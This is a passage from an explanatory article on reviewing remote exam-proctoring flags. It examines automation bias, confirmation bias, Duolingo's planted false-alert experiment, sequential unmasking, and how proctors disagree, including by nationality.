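When nobody watches the recordings, instructors may ignore flags, which may let cheaters go unpunished but doesn't harm honest students. Instructors may also treat a flag as proof and penalize a student without opening the recording. The Iowa auditors were worried about ignored flags, but students have more reason to fear accusations based on unchecked flags.

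Ignored flags may also weaken deterrence. In the Twente survey, a clear majority of students thought that using Proctorio would prevent cheating, so Bergmans and colleagues compared proctoring to a placebo, which works because people believe in it. McFarland argued in Times Higher Education that when scores come back the next morning, students soon realize their teacher can't have watched all the videos. If he is right, the deterrent effect fades, but he had no measurements of how quickly, and his argument suits a company that sells live proctors.

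There is much less evidence about accusations made without watching the recording. Morgan told Inside Higher Ed that it would be "unreasonable and unfair" for faculty members to punish students without looking at the video. McFarland mentioned high-profile incidents in which teachers had wrongly accused students after misusing software-only proctoring. Neither said how many cases there had been.

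The low review rates don't show what happened to students after they were flagged. If an instructor receives 100 flags and reviews 14, the other 86 may have no consequences, or a few of them may lead to a lower grade or a referral. The figures from Iowa and ProctorU would be the same in either case, because they measure only whether somebody reviewed the flag.

Nobody currently knows how often instructors accuse students based on a flag without watching the recording. A university could check, for each referral based on a flag, whether anyone had opened the recording first, but there doesn't seem to be a published audit of this kind. Such an audit would still miss instructors who deduct marks without making a referral, or who simply trust the student less afterward.

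Some procedures make it less likely that an instructor will decide a case without watching the recording. The Florida State University guide recommends that an instructor who suspects a student arrange a Zoom meeting and share the relevant part of the screen recording, which is hard to do without first finding that part. Forms are weaker protection. The University of Iowa once gave instructors a template, *Sample Message*, for telling a student that Proctorio had assigned a high suspicion level because of sound in the room and that the instructor did not believe there had been misconduct. The template already includes the sentence "I've reviewed the video," so an instructor could send the message without having watched anything.

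The template also shows that a flag can burden a student even after a proper review clears them. The student still receives a message about "questionable exam activity" with reminders to find a quiet room, put away phones and notes, and focus on the monitor. Some of this advice may be impossible to follow for a student who shares a house with small children.

### Ways of watching less

Because reviewers cannot watch every recording in full, vendors and researchers have built tools that direct them to part of the material. The simplest tool marks the video's timeline. ExamSoft's *Tips for A.I.-Assisted Exam Integrity Reviews* tells reviewers to select a colored bar to jump to that part of the video. CUSPS's 2019 faculty guide, *Viewing the Proctorio Gradebook*, likewise tells faculty to review the flagged areas. Other guidance covers whether to open the recording at all. Texas A&M University-Commerce's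 *Considerations for Using Online Proctoring Service* requires faculty to complete training that covers how many flags justify a review.

Li and colleagues tried to do better with a tool that ranks the students in a class and then the questions within each student's exam. For every question it counts how often the student's face disappeared, the head turned unusually far, the student copied or pasted, and the student left or returned to the page. The tool rescales each count so that the student with the fewest incidents on that question gets 0 and the student with the most gets 1. It multiplies the four numbers by weights, which are all 1 unless the reviewer changes them, and adds them up:

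risk = (w₁ × face missing) + (w₂ × head turned) + (w₃ × copy or paste) + (w₄ × left or returned)

The reviewer opens the questions with the highest risk, compares the student's movements with those of classmates on the same question, and plays the video of that moment. This can clear a student quickly. In one example, several unusual head movements turned out to be the student taking a drink, though the student had also left the page and pasted something in.

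However, the scaling always gives someone a high score, even in an honest class. If one student looks away twice on a question and everyone else looks away once, that student gets the maximum for head movement. As with Proctorio's abnormalities, the risk is relative to the class, so a reviewer would be wrong to read it as a probability of cheating.

The tool can also miss cheating. It marks a head position as abnormal when it is more than three standard deviations from the student's own average. In a mock exam where participants later reported how they had cheated, the tool missed a student who was looking over the top of the laptop at a second computer. The researchers found him by studying the chart of his head movements. The software marked those moments only after they lowered the threshold to two. At the original threshold, a reviewer who checked only the marked moments would have missed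 them.

Duolingo's proctors review every session of its English test, which is taken at home and used for high-stakes decisions. To make this easier, Shih, Zhao and colleagues designed a plot in which each point represents the direction of the test taker's gaze in one video frame (*AI-assisted Gaze Detection for Proctoring Online Exams*, 2024). A proctor who notices a suspicious glance can select the area around the corresponding point, and the timeline then highlights all the other moments when the person looked the same way.

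Eleven proctors tried the plot on 300 sessions and gave it good ratings in a survey. The survey measured whether they liked it, not whether it helped them catch more cheating or accuse fewer honest people. The researchers had planned an accuracy test but not yet run it. It would compare proctors without the plot, software alone, and proctors with the plot. A panel of proctors would then judge every interval that at least one of the three had marked. The panel would never see a moment that all three missed, just as a reviewer who watches only marked moments never sees the rest. The researchers acknowledge that the resulting detection rates would therefore be upper limits.

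### Argus and the bottom of the list

The clearest account of how much time ranking saves comes from homework rather than exams. *Argus* (Racovan, May et al., 2026) describes a system that looks for signs of AI-written code in a large programming course at Purdue University. Each time students test their program, the course server saves a copy, called a commit. In spring 2026 this produced 381,748 commits across 7,769 submissions, about 49 per submission, which was far too many for the staff to read.

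Argus scores each submission on features of the code and on how the code was produced. The score rises for programming techniques the course hadn't taught, very short working times, and bursts of at least 30 new lines appearing at 15 or more lines per minute. Techniques common in the class count for less, so that an assignment that invites a certain technique doesn't make everyone look suspicious. Staff see the students ranked by score, along with the code behind each indicator.

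Three staff members reviewed the top 300 students, plus anyone in the top 150 on a single assignment. Each spent about eight hours, with a median of 1.5 minutes per student. Borderline cases took five minutes or more. In an informal comparison, reading a student's history without the tool took more than ten minutes. The reviewers worked independently and then met to agree on each case. They decided there was enough evidence to pursue 267 of the 584 students who had taken the first midterm.

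Exam videos are harder to review this quickly. A commit that adds 60 lines in one minute, including a comment naming an AI model, contains much of the evidence, while a reviewer who sees a student glance to the left learns only that something may have been there. Evidence in code can also mislead. Staff found too little evidence to continue with four of the 150 highest-ranked students. Some had pasted text from the assignment description, which looked like a burst, and others had used techniques the course hadn't taught in a way that suggested earlier programming experience.

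Nobody reviewed the students lower down, and Racovan and colleagues accept that they will have missed some cases. They argue that a missed case harms only that student's learning, while a false accusation can do lasting damage. It is reasonable to worry more about false accusations, but missed cases can harm other students too. Bergmans and colleagues, writing about online exams, argue that a degree loses its value for everybody if the university can't reliably test what students know.

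The staff may have missed many cases. At least 117 of the 267 students they decided to pursue ranked outside the top 150 overall, so cases clearly weren't confined to the top of the list. The staff could have estimated how many they missed by reviewing a random sample of the students they skipped. At 1.5 minutes per student, a sample of 50 would have taken each reviewer 75 minutes.

A similar sample of exam recordings would take longer to review, since ten unflagged 90-minute recordings take 15 hours to watch in full. But it might reveal possible cheating that reviewers would otherwise miss. In the Louisville study, reviewers who stopped after the high and medium sessions would have missed eight of the 12 recordings with possible cheating.

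## How an alert steers the reviewer

A reviewer who skipped those eight low-priority recordings would be making an omission error, one of the two errors that come with automation bias. An omission error is missing a problem because the automated system did not report it, so a cheater whose session has no flags gets through. A commission error is acting on what the system reports without checking it, or despite evidence against it, so a false flag puts an honest student under suspicion.

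### Errors with an automated aid

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Eighty undergraduates used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point, which happened 100 times over eight trials. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers told this group that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right.

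The aid gave no alert for six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these wrong instructions, and only one student followed none.

The aid still helped overall, because it was right about the remaining 88 events. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, and those without it to 83.68. Skitka and colleagues wrote in 1999 that the unaided group outperformed the aided one. In the NASA figures, that is true of the six unannounced events but not of the total. Exam software could likewise help reviewers find more cheaters and still lead them into errors they wouldn't have made alone.

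Students who thought the aid was often wrong made fewer errors, while those who felt that it relieved them of responsibility made more. These are correlations among 39 people, so they don't establish what caused the errors. But they suggest a problem with the vendors' position that the instructor always decides, because an instructor may feel that the software has already decided.

A second experiment in the NASA report tested remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. The researchers told some students that they could check the aid's instructions and others that they must. They taught a third group about the two kinds of error and how to prevent them. Half the students also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction. Requiring students to check, showing the prompt and adding a second person did not reduce either kind of error. Students who were taught about the errors made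 fewer commission errors, on average 2.59 out of six compared with 3.84 for those with the usual training, but the teaching had no effect on omission errors.

University guidance that tells instructors not to rely on a flag alone closely resembles the order that didn't work. However, the students had only seconds to respond while their hands were busy with the joystick, whereas an exam reviewer can pause and rewind. But the students also had gauges that were always right, and a recording of someone looking down gives the reviewer nothing as definite to check a flag against.

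### Whether professionals do better

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 experiments with 19,774 participants. The experiments most often measured automation bias by how frequently people agreed with a wrong recommendation. Healthcare was the most common setting, and one of the clearest results comes from radiologists.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent.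 The researchers simulated the product and chose its error rate, so the size of the drop may not carry over to hospitals. Still, professional skill does not seem to be enough protection against wrong suggestions.

Romeo and Conti report that less experienced radiologists made more commission errors, while omission errors were similar at every level of experience. In another experiment they describe, people had more trouble noticing a target that the AI had missed than rejecting a false alarm. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating AI in clinical decisions, describes a related mechanism in which clinicians take a low-risk score or the absence of an alert as reassurance. The viewing rules at Twente relied on the same reassurance, requiring only a spot check when the suspicion level was low.

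*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In all four that did not, experts worked on tasks that fitted their jobs. Five of the nine that did used online workers, who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the size and persistence of the bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

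Instructors don't clearly belong to one group. They are experts in the subject of the exam but probably not in interpreting webcam recordings. The outcome matters a great deal to the student, but an instructor with 150 sessions to review, like the online workers, benefits from finishing quickly.

Two experiments suggest that telling people they are responsible isn't enough. In a personnel selection study that Romeo and Conti describe, people checked the AI's recommendations more thoroughly when they were told about its possible errors, but emphasizing their responsibility had no significant effect. Similarly, in the NASA experiment, learning about errors helped, but an order to verify didn't. A university would therefore probably do better to show instructors examples of false flags than to remind them that the decision is theirs.

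### Not looking and not believing

A reviewer can follow a false flag in two ways. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* calls it weak automation bias when people follow a system without consulting contrary evidence that is easily available, and strong automation bias when they follow it despite knowing about that evidence. An instructor who acts on the flag without opening the recording shows the weak form. An instructor who opens it, sees the student writing on permitted scratch paper and still refers the case because the flag's level was high shows the strong form.

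Requiring instructors to open recordings would address only the weak form. The strong form is harder to prevent, partly because trusting the software over one's own eyes is sometimes reasonable. Coghlan and colleagues point out that if the AI is supposed to detect more than a careful observer of the same images could, its users are meant to give its judgment some independent weight. A reviewer who sees nothing wrong in a flagged clip can always suppose that the software detected something subtle. That would be a good reason to defer only if vendors had shown that their software detects such things accurately.

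### Confirmation bias and the fingerprint experts

Confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and interpret evidence so that it fits an existing suspicion, can occur without any software. An instructor may suspect a student because of a sudden improvement in grades or a tip from a classmate, and then find support in whatever the recording contains. If the software gave the session a low rating, an instructor with automation bias would drop the suspicion, while one with confirmation bias would keep it and look for what the software had missed.

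People may also follow an algorithm only when it agrees with them. In one experiment in Romeo and Conti's review, participants received an algorithm's scores to help them decide whether to end teachers' contracts. They were more inclined to act on a low score when the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name than when the teacher had a Dutch name and a similar score. If they had simply deferred to the algorithm, the names would have made no difference.

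The best-known evidence that context can change an expert's reading comes from fingerprints. Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, tested five fingerprint examiners with an average of 17 years of experience. The examiners had agreed to be tested at some point in the following year but didn't know when. A colleague asked each of them to compare two prints and said they were the pair the FBI had wrongly matched after the Madrid train bombings. The prints actually came from one of the examiner's own old cases, which they had judged a definite match about five years earlier. Two other experts, who hadn't been told the story, had confirmed that all five pairs matched.

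Dror and colleagues told the examiners to ignore the background and judge only the prints, but four of the five still changed their decisions. Three called the prints a definite non-match, and the fourth found too little information to decide.

Five examiners are a very small sample, and being told that a match was a famous mistake is a much stronger hint than a suspicion level. The experiment also had no group that re-examined old prints without the story, so some of the changes may have been ordinary inconsistency. Dror and colleagues argued that even if they had tested 50 examiners and only the same four had been swayed, that would be too many for evidence that can send people to prison. Later results have been milder. In one experiment, misleading context made fingerprint examiners less willing to give a definite answer but didn't increase their errors.

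An earlier experiment by the same group is perhaps more useful for exam review. University students were more likely to call two unclear fingerprints a match when they saw them in an emotional context, but the context had very little effect when the prints plainly matched or plainly didn't. If exam reviewers respond the same way, a flag will hardly affect their judgment when the recording shows a second person dictating answers, but will affect it much more when the recording shows a student looking down.

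### One glance, with and without the flag

Suppose a student looks down for six seconds, 41 minutes into a 90-minute statistics exam. The exam allows scratch paper but not phones, and the camera doesn't show the desk. A reviewer who came across this moment without a flag would have to work out what the student was doing. The student might be calculating, looking for a key on the keyboard, resting their eyes or reading a phone. They might also just be thinking, since Shih and colleagues note that test takers naturally look at arbitrary spots while they think. The reviewer could check whether the student's shoulder was moving as if writing, what question was on the screen, and whether the answer changed afterwards.

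Now the software adds a label, such as "looked away from screen." The reviewer checks whether the student looked away, and can tell immediately from the clip. The label is accurate but does not show whether the student broke a rule, because this exam gives students a reason to look down. A reviewer who confirms the label may feel that they have also confirmed the suspicion. *Watching the watchers* (2022) raises a similar concern about Examplify, an exam program that checks students' faces during the test. A turned head or a change in the light can make the check fail and send the session to a proctor. The paper warns that the way the program presents the failure may create a presumption of guilt, but it did not measure the effect on proctors.

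The timestamp narrows the search further. The reviewer opens the recording at 41 minutes, watches 20 seconds and moves on to the next mark, as the Twente reviewers did when they clicked through the highlights. This saves a lot of time, but the explanation may be outside those 20 seconds. Perhaps the student picked up a pencil a minute earlier, or looked down during every calculation question and no others. Romeo and Conti describe a comparable experiment in which radiologists saw heatmaps of the areas an AI had marked as suspicious. The maps helped when the AI was right and encouraged over-diagnosis when it was wrong, probably because the radiologists neglected the areas that weren't highlighted. But the groups in the experiment did not differ significantly overall, so the effect may be small.

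A tool like Duolingo's gaze plot could restore some of the context. If the student's other downward glances coincide with the calculation questions, they support the innocent explanation. But a reviewer who is already suspicious might treat 30 highlighted moments on the timeline as 30 offences.

Finally, the reviewer sees that the session has a suspicion level of 72, shown in red, and ranks third in the class. By now the reviewer is asking where the student cheated, not whether they did. If the glance turns out to be innocent, the reviewer is likely to go on through the other marks until something looks bad. The software used the head movement to calculate the level, so a reviewer who treats the level as separate evidence supporting the clip is counting the same glance twice. The rest of the 72 might come from traffic noise. In the personnel study, displays that combined a lot of data into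 a few figures made people check less, although their decisions were no worse.

The footage is the same at every step, and the reviewer would probably never have seen it in a session with a level of 13. No experiment seems to have separated the effects of the label, the timestamp and the score on exam reviewers. However, one good test has examined what happens when reviewers receive an entirely false alert.

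### Duolingo's planted alerts

Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee (2025), in *When Machines Mislead*, attached false alerts to real Duolingo English Test sessions and recorded how often proctors accepted them. The alerts were for copy-typing, which is typing out text from another source, such as an answer on a phone, instead of composing it. Duolingo's software looks for copy-typing by measuring how long a person holds each key and the time between keystrokes. At the threshold used in the experiment, it flags an estimated 1 percent of people who are not copy-typing.

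The alert goes to a trained proctor, whose instructions are to treat it as preliminary and look for independent evidence of cheating in the recording.

For each of two studies, the researchers randomly chose 170 sessions in which the software had not flagged copy-typing, proctors had found no misconduct, and nobody had asked for a second review because the case was difficult. They added a false copy-typing alert to each session and mixed the sessions into the proctors' normal work. The proctors didn't know that any alerts were false. The test takers already had their certified scores, so the proctors' decisions couldn't affect them.

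The first study ran from January 30 to February 13, 2025. Under its guidelines, proctors were to review the video for suspicious behaviors, such as irregular typing patterns, unusual body movements and irregular eye movements. On March 28, Duolingo removed irregular typing from the examples and added the presence of an external resource. It also told proctors not to apply the flag if they saw no suspicious behavior. The second study, with 170 different sessions, ran from July 15 to July 31 under the new guidelines.

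Removing irregular typing was probably the most important of these changes. The software had based its alerts on typing, so a proctor who accepted an alert because the typing looked irregular was using the same kind of evidence again. The software could flag a slow or hesitant typist who had copied nothing, and the proctor could then accept the alert for the same reason.

The table below shows the share of alerts that proctors rejected, with the number of test takers in each nationality group in brackets. The percentages come from statistical models, and those for the planted alerts allow for some proctors being stricter than others. The p-value is the probability of a change at least this large if rejection rates had stayed the same. Researchers usually call a change statistically significant when its p-value is below .05.

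| Alerts rejected | Original guidelines | Revised guidelines | p-value of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All planted alerts | 50% | 71% | .001 |
| Planted, Western test takers | 68% (25) | 87% (30) | .104 |
| Planted, Chinese test takers | 18% (28) | 71% (17) | .001 |
| Planted, Indian test takers | 40% (15) | 58% (19) | .303 |
| Genuine alerts | 9% | 13% | .003 |

Under the original guidelines, proctors accepted half of the alerts the researchers had invented, even though other proctors had already cleared all of those sessions. Under the revised guidelines, they still accepted 29 percent. The paper describes the rate as roughly one in three, which fits the second study but understates the first.

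### Who benefited from the new guidelines

In the first study, proctors rejected only 18 percent of the false alerts on Chinese test takers, compared with 68 percent for Western ones (Americans, Canadians and French people). In the second study, the gap shrank from 50 points to 16 and was no longer statistically significant.

Indian test takers did not catch up in the same way. Their gap with the Western group was 28 points under the original guidelines and 29 under the revised ones. The difference was significant only in the second study, but the groups were too small to conclude that the gap widened. Both groups' rates went up by about the same amount.

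The paper's discussion section calls the Western group's rise from 68 to 87 percent significant, but its results section gives a p-value of .104, which is not significant. Only the Chinese group's improvement was statistically significant. The guidelines may still have helped the other groups, because 25 and 30 test takers are too few to detect a moderate improvement reliably.

Belzak and colleagues suggest that the differences may arise from a mismatch between proctors and test takers. Of the proctors, 46 percent came from the Americas and 24 percent from Europe, but only 13 percent from Asia. The old typing criterion may also have contributed. People who normally write in another script might type English in ways that look irregular to an American proctor, in which case removing the criterion would have helped them most. The experiment can't test this explanation because Duolingo made all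 the guideline changes at once.

### Whether the guidelines let more cheaters through

Proctors also rejected more genuine alerts after the revision, 13 percent instead of 9. "Genuine" means only that the software really produced the alert. Belzak and colleagues describe a trade-off in which proctors became more cautious but also more likely to dismiss valid cases, but they acknowledge that they don't know which of the genuine alerts were correct. Some of the test takers will have been honest, and proctors were right to reject those alerts.

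The figures could also be explained without any additional cheaters escaping. Suppose 18 percent of the genuine alerts were false, and proctors rejected these as often as the planted ones but never rejected a correct alert. They would then have rejected 9 percent of genuine alerts under the old guidelines (half of 18) and 13 percent under the new ones (71 percent of 18), which are the rates Duolingo observed.

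This is only one possibility. Proctors may find real false alarms harder to recognize than planted ones, and then some of the extra alerts they reject could well involve cheaters. Duolingo would have to know who had copied to settle the question, for instance by paying people to copy-type in a simulated test. Until then, the fall in accepted false alerts is well supported, but the effect on missed cheaters remains uncertain.

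### How far the result applies

The planted alerts may have been unusually easy to reject. The researchers attached them to sessions that the detection software rated very unlikely to involve copy-typing, with an average score equivalent to a probability of about 0.2 percent. These sessions had also passed an earlier review without difficulty. Real false alarms come from sessions in which the typing did resemble copying. The test taker may have paused for a long time and then typed quickly, or kept looking at the keyboard, and a proctor would see that in the video. The rejection rates of 50 and 71 percent are therefore probably higher than they would be for real false alarms.

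The alert may not account for all the accepted cases. The researchers selected sessions that a proctor had already cleared, and some may have been doubtful sessions that happened to get a lenient reviewer. Another proctor might have reported a few of these without any alert. The experiment didn't measure this, because it had no comparison group of cleared sessions reviewed again without an alert. Still, it seems unlikely that proctors would have found copy-typing in half of the sessions unprompted.

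The effect of the guidelines is also less certain than it appears in the table. The two studies used different sessions and took place more than five months apart. The test's visual design changed in between, and the proctors may have gained experience or learned from other cases. The software's average scores for the two sets of sessions were very similar, which makes a large difference in typing behavior less likely but doesn't rule out other differences.

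All three researchers worked for Duolingo, which has an interest in showing that its test is secure and fair. That interest is less likely to explain the finding that proctors accepted half of the false alerts, since it is unflattering to the company. The finding that new guidelines improved matters is more favorable and deserves more caution. An outside group should repeat it before other exam providers rely on the size of the improvement.

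Duolingo's proctors also differ from most people who review university exams. They review recordings as a job, follow written criteria, and don't know the test takers. An instructor may have no criteria and may already have an opinion of the student. But an instructor knows the exam's rules and has often read the student's earlier work, which could clear an honest student more quickly than any video. Instructors might reject more or fewer false flags than Duolingo's proctors, but nobody seems to have tested this by planting false flags for instructors to review.

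Duolingo's experiment is still the best evidence that written instructions can change what reviewers do with a false alert. The order to verify in the NASA experiment had no such effect, and the wording may explain the difference. "You must verify" tells people to make an effort but not what to look for or when to reject the alert. Duolingo's revision named the behaviors that count, removed one that duplicated the software's own evidence, and told proctors what to do if they found nothing. A university could copy that approach in a few sentences, starting with a rule that looking down doesn't count when the exam allows scratch paper.

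### Judging the recording before seeing the alert

Forensic scientists have proposed changing the order in which a reviewer learns things, which better guidelines don't do. Under their method, called sequential unmasking, examiners study the evidence and record their judgment before they see information that might bias them. They may change their minds afterwards, but the first judgment stays on file and they have to explain the change.

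For an exam recording, the reviewer would first read the rules, the permitted materials and any approved accommodations, which are needed to interpret what the student does. The suspicion level, label and class ranking would stay hidden. The reviewer would watch a clip, write down what the student did and whether it broke a rule, and only then see the alert. Some clips would have to come from unflagged moments. Otherwise, the reviewer would know that the software had flagged every clip, and hiding the label would achieve little.

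Nobody seems to have published a trial of this procedure with exam recordings. The Twente reviewers could see the suspicion levels and marked moments from the start. Shih and colleagues planned a comparison that would test whether the gaze plot helps, but not whether it matters when the proctor sees it.

The closest evidence comes from experiments, mostly outside education, on the order in which people see AI advice. Romeo and Conti describe one in which people who saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own judgment were significantly more likely to agree with it when it was wrong. In another, researchers used several methods to make participants think harder before accepting the AI's answer, including having some make an initial decision before seeing the advice. Taken together, these groups were less likely to rely on wrong advice than participants who received the advice with an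 explanation.

Results were more mixed in medical diagnosis, where seeing the AI's advice first improved accuracy overall but misled people more when the advice was wrong. When people judged first, some clung to their initial opinion and others trusted the AI too much afterwards, depending on whether it had agreed with them. Judging first can therefore produce its own confirmation bias. An instructor who writes "probably cheating" after watching a clip may be reluctant to withdraw it, even if the alert turns out to be only for a lost internet connection.

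Making an initial judgment doesn't stop people from changing a right answer to a wrong one, either. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants diagnosed X-rays before receiving any AI feedback and again after receiving all of it. Wrong feedback reduced accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students, while correct feedback raised it by 13.4 points. The losses are much smaller than those of the mammogram readers, but the order of the steps may not be the reason, because the two studies used different images and readers. Recording both diagnoses did let the researchers see how often the AI had changed people's minds. A hearing panel could use the same kind of record to see whether a reviewer found nothing wrong until the suspicion level appeared.

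The extra viewing time is a serious obstacle. If an instructor has 30 flagged clips of two minutes each, adding the same number of unflagged clips doubles the viewing time from one hour to two, not counting any writing. Reviewers might also dislike the procedure. In the experiment that made people think harder, participants trusted and preferred the simpler systems, even though they made worse decisions with those systems when the AI was wrong. Time pressure can also undo some of the benefit. In an experiment with a similar order of steps, the AI had a stronger influence on people who had less time for their final decision, while people who had longer to look at the material beforehand were more likely to trust their own judgment.

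Current software doesn't make the procedure easy, because an instructor who opens the results normally sees the ranking first. Proctorio may allow a partial workaround, since instructors can change the weights after an exam. They could set all the weights to zero, watch some recordings, write down their judgments and then restore the weights. The software might still display abnormalities or individual marks, so having a colleague or member of support staff pick out the clips would be more reliable.

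Duolingo already has most of what a proper trial would need. It could plant false alerts again, show them to half the proctors immediately and to the other half only after they had recorded a judgment, and compare how many each group accepted. Including recordings of people who had agreed to copy-type would also show how many cheaters each procedure misses.

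## Why reviewers disagree about the same behaviour

Under Duolingo's original guidelines, proctors accepted half of the planted alerts and rejected the other half. This split may have come partly from the sessions, because some honest people look more suspicious than others, and partly from the proctors. To allow for differences between proctors, Belzak and colleagues gave each one a separate term in their statistical model, which adds a fixed amount to the logarithm of the odds that the proctor rejects an alert. If the average proctor rejects 50 percent of false alerts, a proctor with a term of +1 would reject 73 percent and a proctor with a term of −1 only 27 percent. Those two values are only illustrations, but with a spread like that, an honest person's result would depend heavily on which proctor reviewed the recording.

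### Strictness and inconsistency

Measuring disagreement directly requires several people to judge the same sessions. For example, if reviewers A, B and C each watch the same ten recordings, A might report recordings 1 to 4, B might report 1 and 2, and C might report 5 and 6.

A and B reach the same verdict on eight of the ten recordings. They differ because A is stricter, reporting everyone B reports and two more. B and C are equally strict, each reporting two recordings, but they agree on only six because they suspect different students. Someone who compared only the number of students each reviewer reported would see that A is stricter but miss the disagreement between B and C.

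The percentage of matching verdicts can also look better than it is. Two reviewers who each reported 5 percent of sessions at random would still agree about 90 percent of the time, because both would clear nearly everyone. Researchers often correct for this with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. A and B agree on 80 percent of the recordings, compared with 56 percent expected by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.55. B and C agree on 60 percent, compared with 68 percent expected by chance, so their kappa is negative, at −0.25.

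The two kinds of disagreement need different remedies. An institution can show A the threshold its other reviewers use. Changing the threshold wouldn't help B and C, who have different ideas of what suspicious behaviour looks like and need clearer criteria or better evidence. Reviewers can also reverse their own earlier decisions, as the fingerprint examiners did, but this shows up only if someone gives a reviewer the same recording twice.

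### Lenient and strict proctors at Duolingo

Belzak, Lockwood and Attali (2024), in *Measuring Variability in Proctor Decision Making on High‐Stakes Assessments*, tracked proctors' decisions on the Duolingo English Test over time. They found systematic differences that resembled a personal trait, with each proctor falling somewhere between lenient and strict. On Duolingo's blog, one of the researchers called the variability small to moderate, comparable to that among medical professionals measuring how fast patients breathe or emergency nurses judging how ill patients are.

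That comparison is only partly reassuring, because a nurse can check the patient again ten minutes later, while reviewers judge a test taker on one recording. Duolingo allows appeals against some invalid results, but only within 72 hours.

The proctors' verdicts were "OK," "Rules Broken" or "Cheating." Two proctors were more likely to agree about cheating, such as plagiarism, than about broken rules, such as looking away excessively, probably because of the evidence they have. For suspected plagiarism, the software shows the proctor the overlapping text, and the proctor decides whether it is a common phrase or substantial copying. Everyone looks away at some point, so the proctor has to decide how much is excessive and whether the person was thinking or reading something. Two careful proctors can disagree on both questions after watching the same glance.

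Proctors agree least about rule-breaking. Duolingo considered this encouraging because a cheating verdict has the heavier penalty, suspension from the test. But a test taker who has broken the rules doesn't receive a certified score either, which can delay a university application.

### What made the proctors converge

Agreement between proctors improved during the study. Variability in their judgements about looking away fell by more than 50 percent on one measure. Duolingo's researchers named three likely causes. The company retrained proctors whose decisions were far from everyone else's, such as those who judged too many people to be looking away. It introduced automated tools, including detectors for plagiarism and multiple keyboards. It also tracked variability every month and investigated any increase.

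Duolingo's *DET technical manual* (2025) describes the system that grew out of this work. At least two proctors review each session independently, and a senior proctor or operations manager can add a third review. Monthly reports cover each proctor's decisions over the previous 12 months and identify proctors who use a flag unusually often or rarely. Proctors also judge the same practice sessions and immediately learn what most of their colleagues decided. Senior proctors discuss difficult sessions with junior ones, and everyone takes weekly quizzes on changes to the process.

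The 12-month window is important because small samples make ordinary reviewers look strict or lenient. A proctor who reports 5 percent of sessions in the long run will report about ten in a batch of 200, but anything from four to 16 would be normal. The comparison also assumes that proctors receive similar sessions. A proctor whose batch includes many people who cheated will look strict without being so.

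The study doesn't establish how much each measure contributed. Duolingo made the changes on a live test without a comparison group, and proctors probably also gained experience in the meantime. Still, the improvement suggests that a reviewer's strictness can change. A university with one reviewer who reports three times as many students as the others has reason to try retraining before concluding that reviewers simply differ.

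### Why agreement doesn't show accuracy

About 90 percent of proctors agreed with Duolingo's plagiarism detector when it identified plagiarism. The detector may usually be right, or proctors may tend to approve whatever it reports. The planted alerts show why we can't tell which from this figure, since proctors accepted genuine copy-typing alerts at almost the same rate and still approved many invented ones.

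Plagiarism is easier to check than copy-typing, so the 90 percent figure may well reflect good judgment. But it covers only the cases the detector flagged. A proctor who agreed with every plagiarism alert might still miss every copied answer the detector missed.

Agreement between people doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Duolingo's practice tool treats the majority's decision as the consensus answer. If eight out of ten proctors wrongly think a test taker hunting for keys on an unfamiliar keyboard is reading notes, the tool will correct the two who were right, raising agreement but lowering accuracy.

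Duolingo argues in a blog post that reducing variability between proctors makes honest people more likely to receive a certified score and dishonest people less likely. That follows only if the proctors converge on correct decisions. If a company trains its lenient proctors to match strict ones who misread innocent glances, more honest people will lose their scores, even though the monitoring reports will show an improvement.

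Measurement Incorporated's *The Quest for Consistency* describes mixing essays that experts have already scored into raters' normal work, so that the company can compare each rater's scores with the experts'. This only partly shows whether raters are right, because the experts may be wrong too. Exam reviewers could be checked against a better reference, because researchers can ask volunteers to cheat or to take the test honestly, so they know who cheated. The Twente experiment had recordings of this kind. If several reviewers judged the same set of recordings, researchers could measure both how often they agreed and how often they were right.

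Better evidence can also reduce disagreement without the risk of training reviewers to make the same mistake. Duolingo now requires a second camera, usually a phone, to film the computer and keyboard during the test, so proctors have to guess less often whether someone was looking at the keys.

### Nationality

A reviewer's overall reporting rate can hide differences in how they treat particular groups. Suppose half of a proctor's sessions involve people from the proctor's own country. A proctor who reports 2 percent of those sessions and 8 percent of the rest has an overall rate of 5 percent, the same as a colleague who reports 5 percent of both groups. A monthly report on total flags would not distinguish the two proctors.

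In *Evaluating Fairness in AI-Assisted Remote Proctoring*, Belzak, Burstein and von Davier (2025) tested whether the gender, age or nationality of proctors and test takers affected who got flagged for breaking the rules. Gender and age did not seem to matter, but proctors were generally less likely to identify violations by test takers of a similar nationality and more likely to identify violations by those of other nationalities. The researchers wrote only that nationality "may influence" decisions.

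The pattern doesn't show which decisions were wrong. Proctors may excuse too much in people who resemble them. Or they may judge those people more accurately, because they know what someone from their own country looks like when concentrating, and make their mistakes with everyone else. Either way, the burden falls unevenly on test takers, because few of Duolingo's proctors come from Asia and a Chinese test taker will rarely get a reviewer with a similar background. Assigning two proctors to a session helps only if their backgrounds differ.

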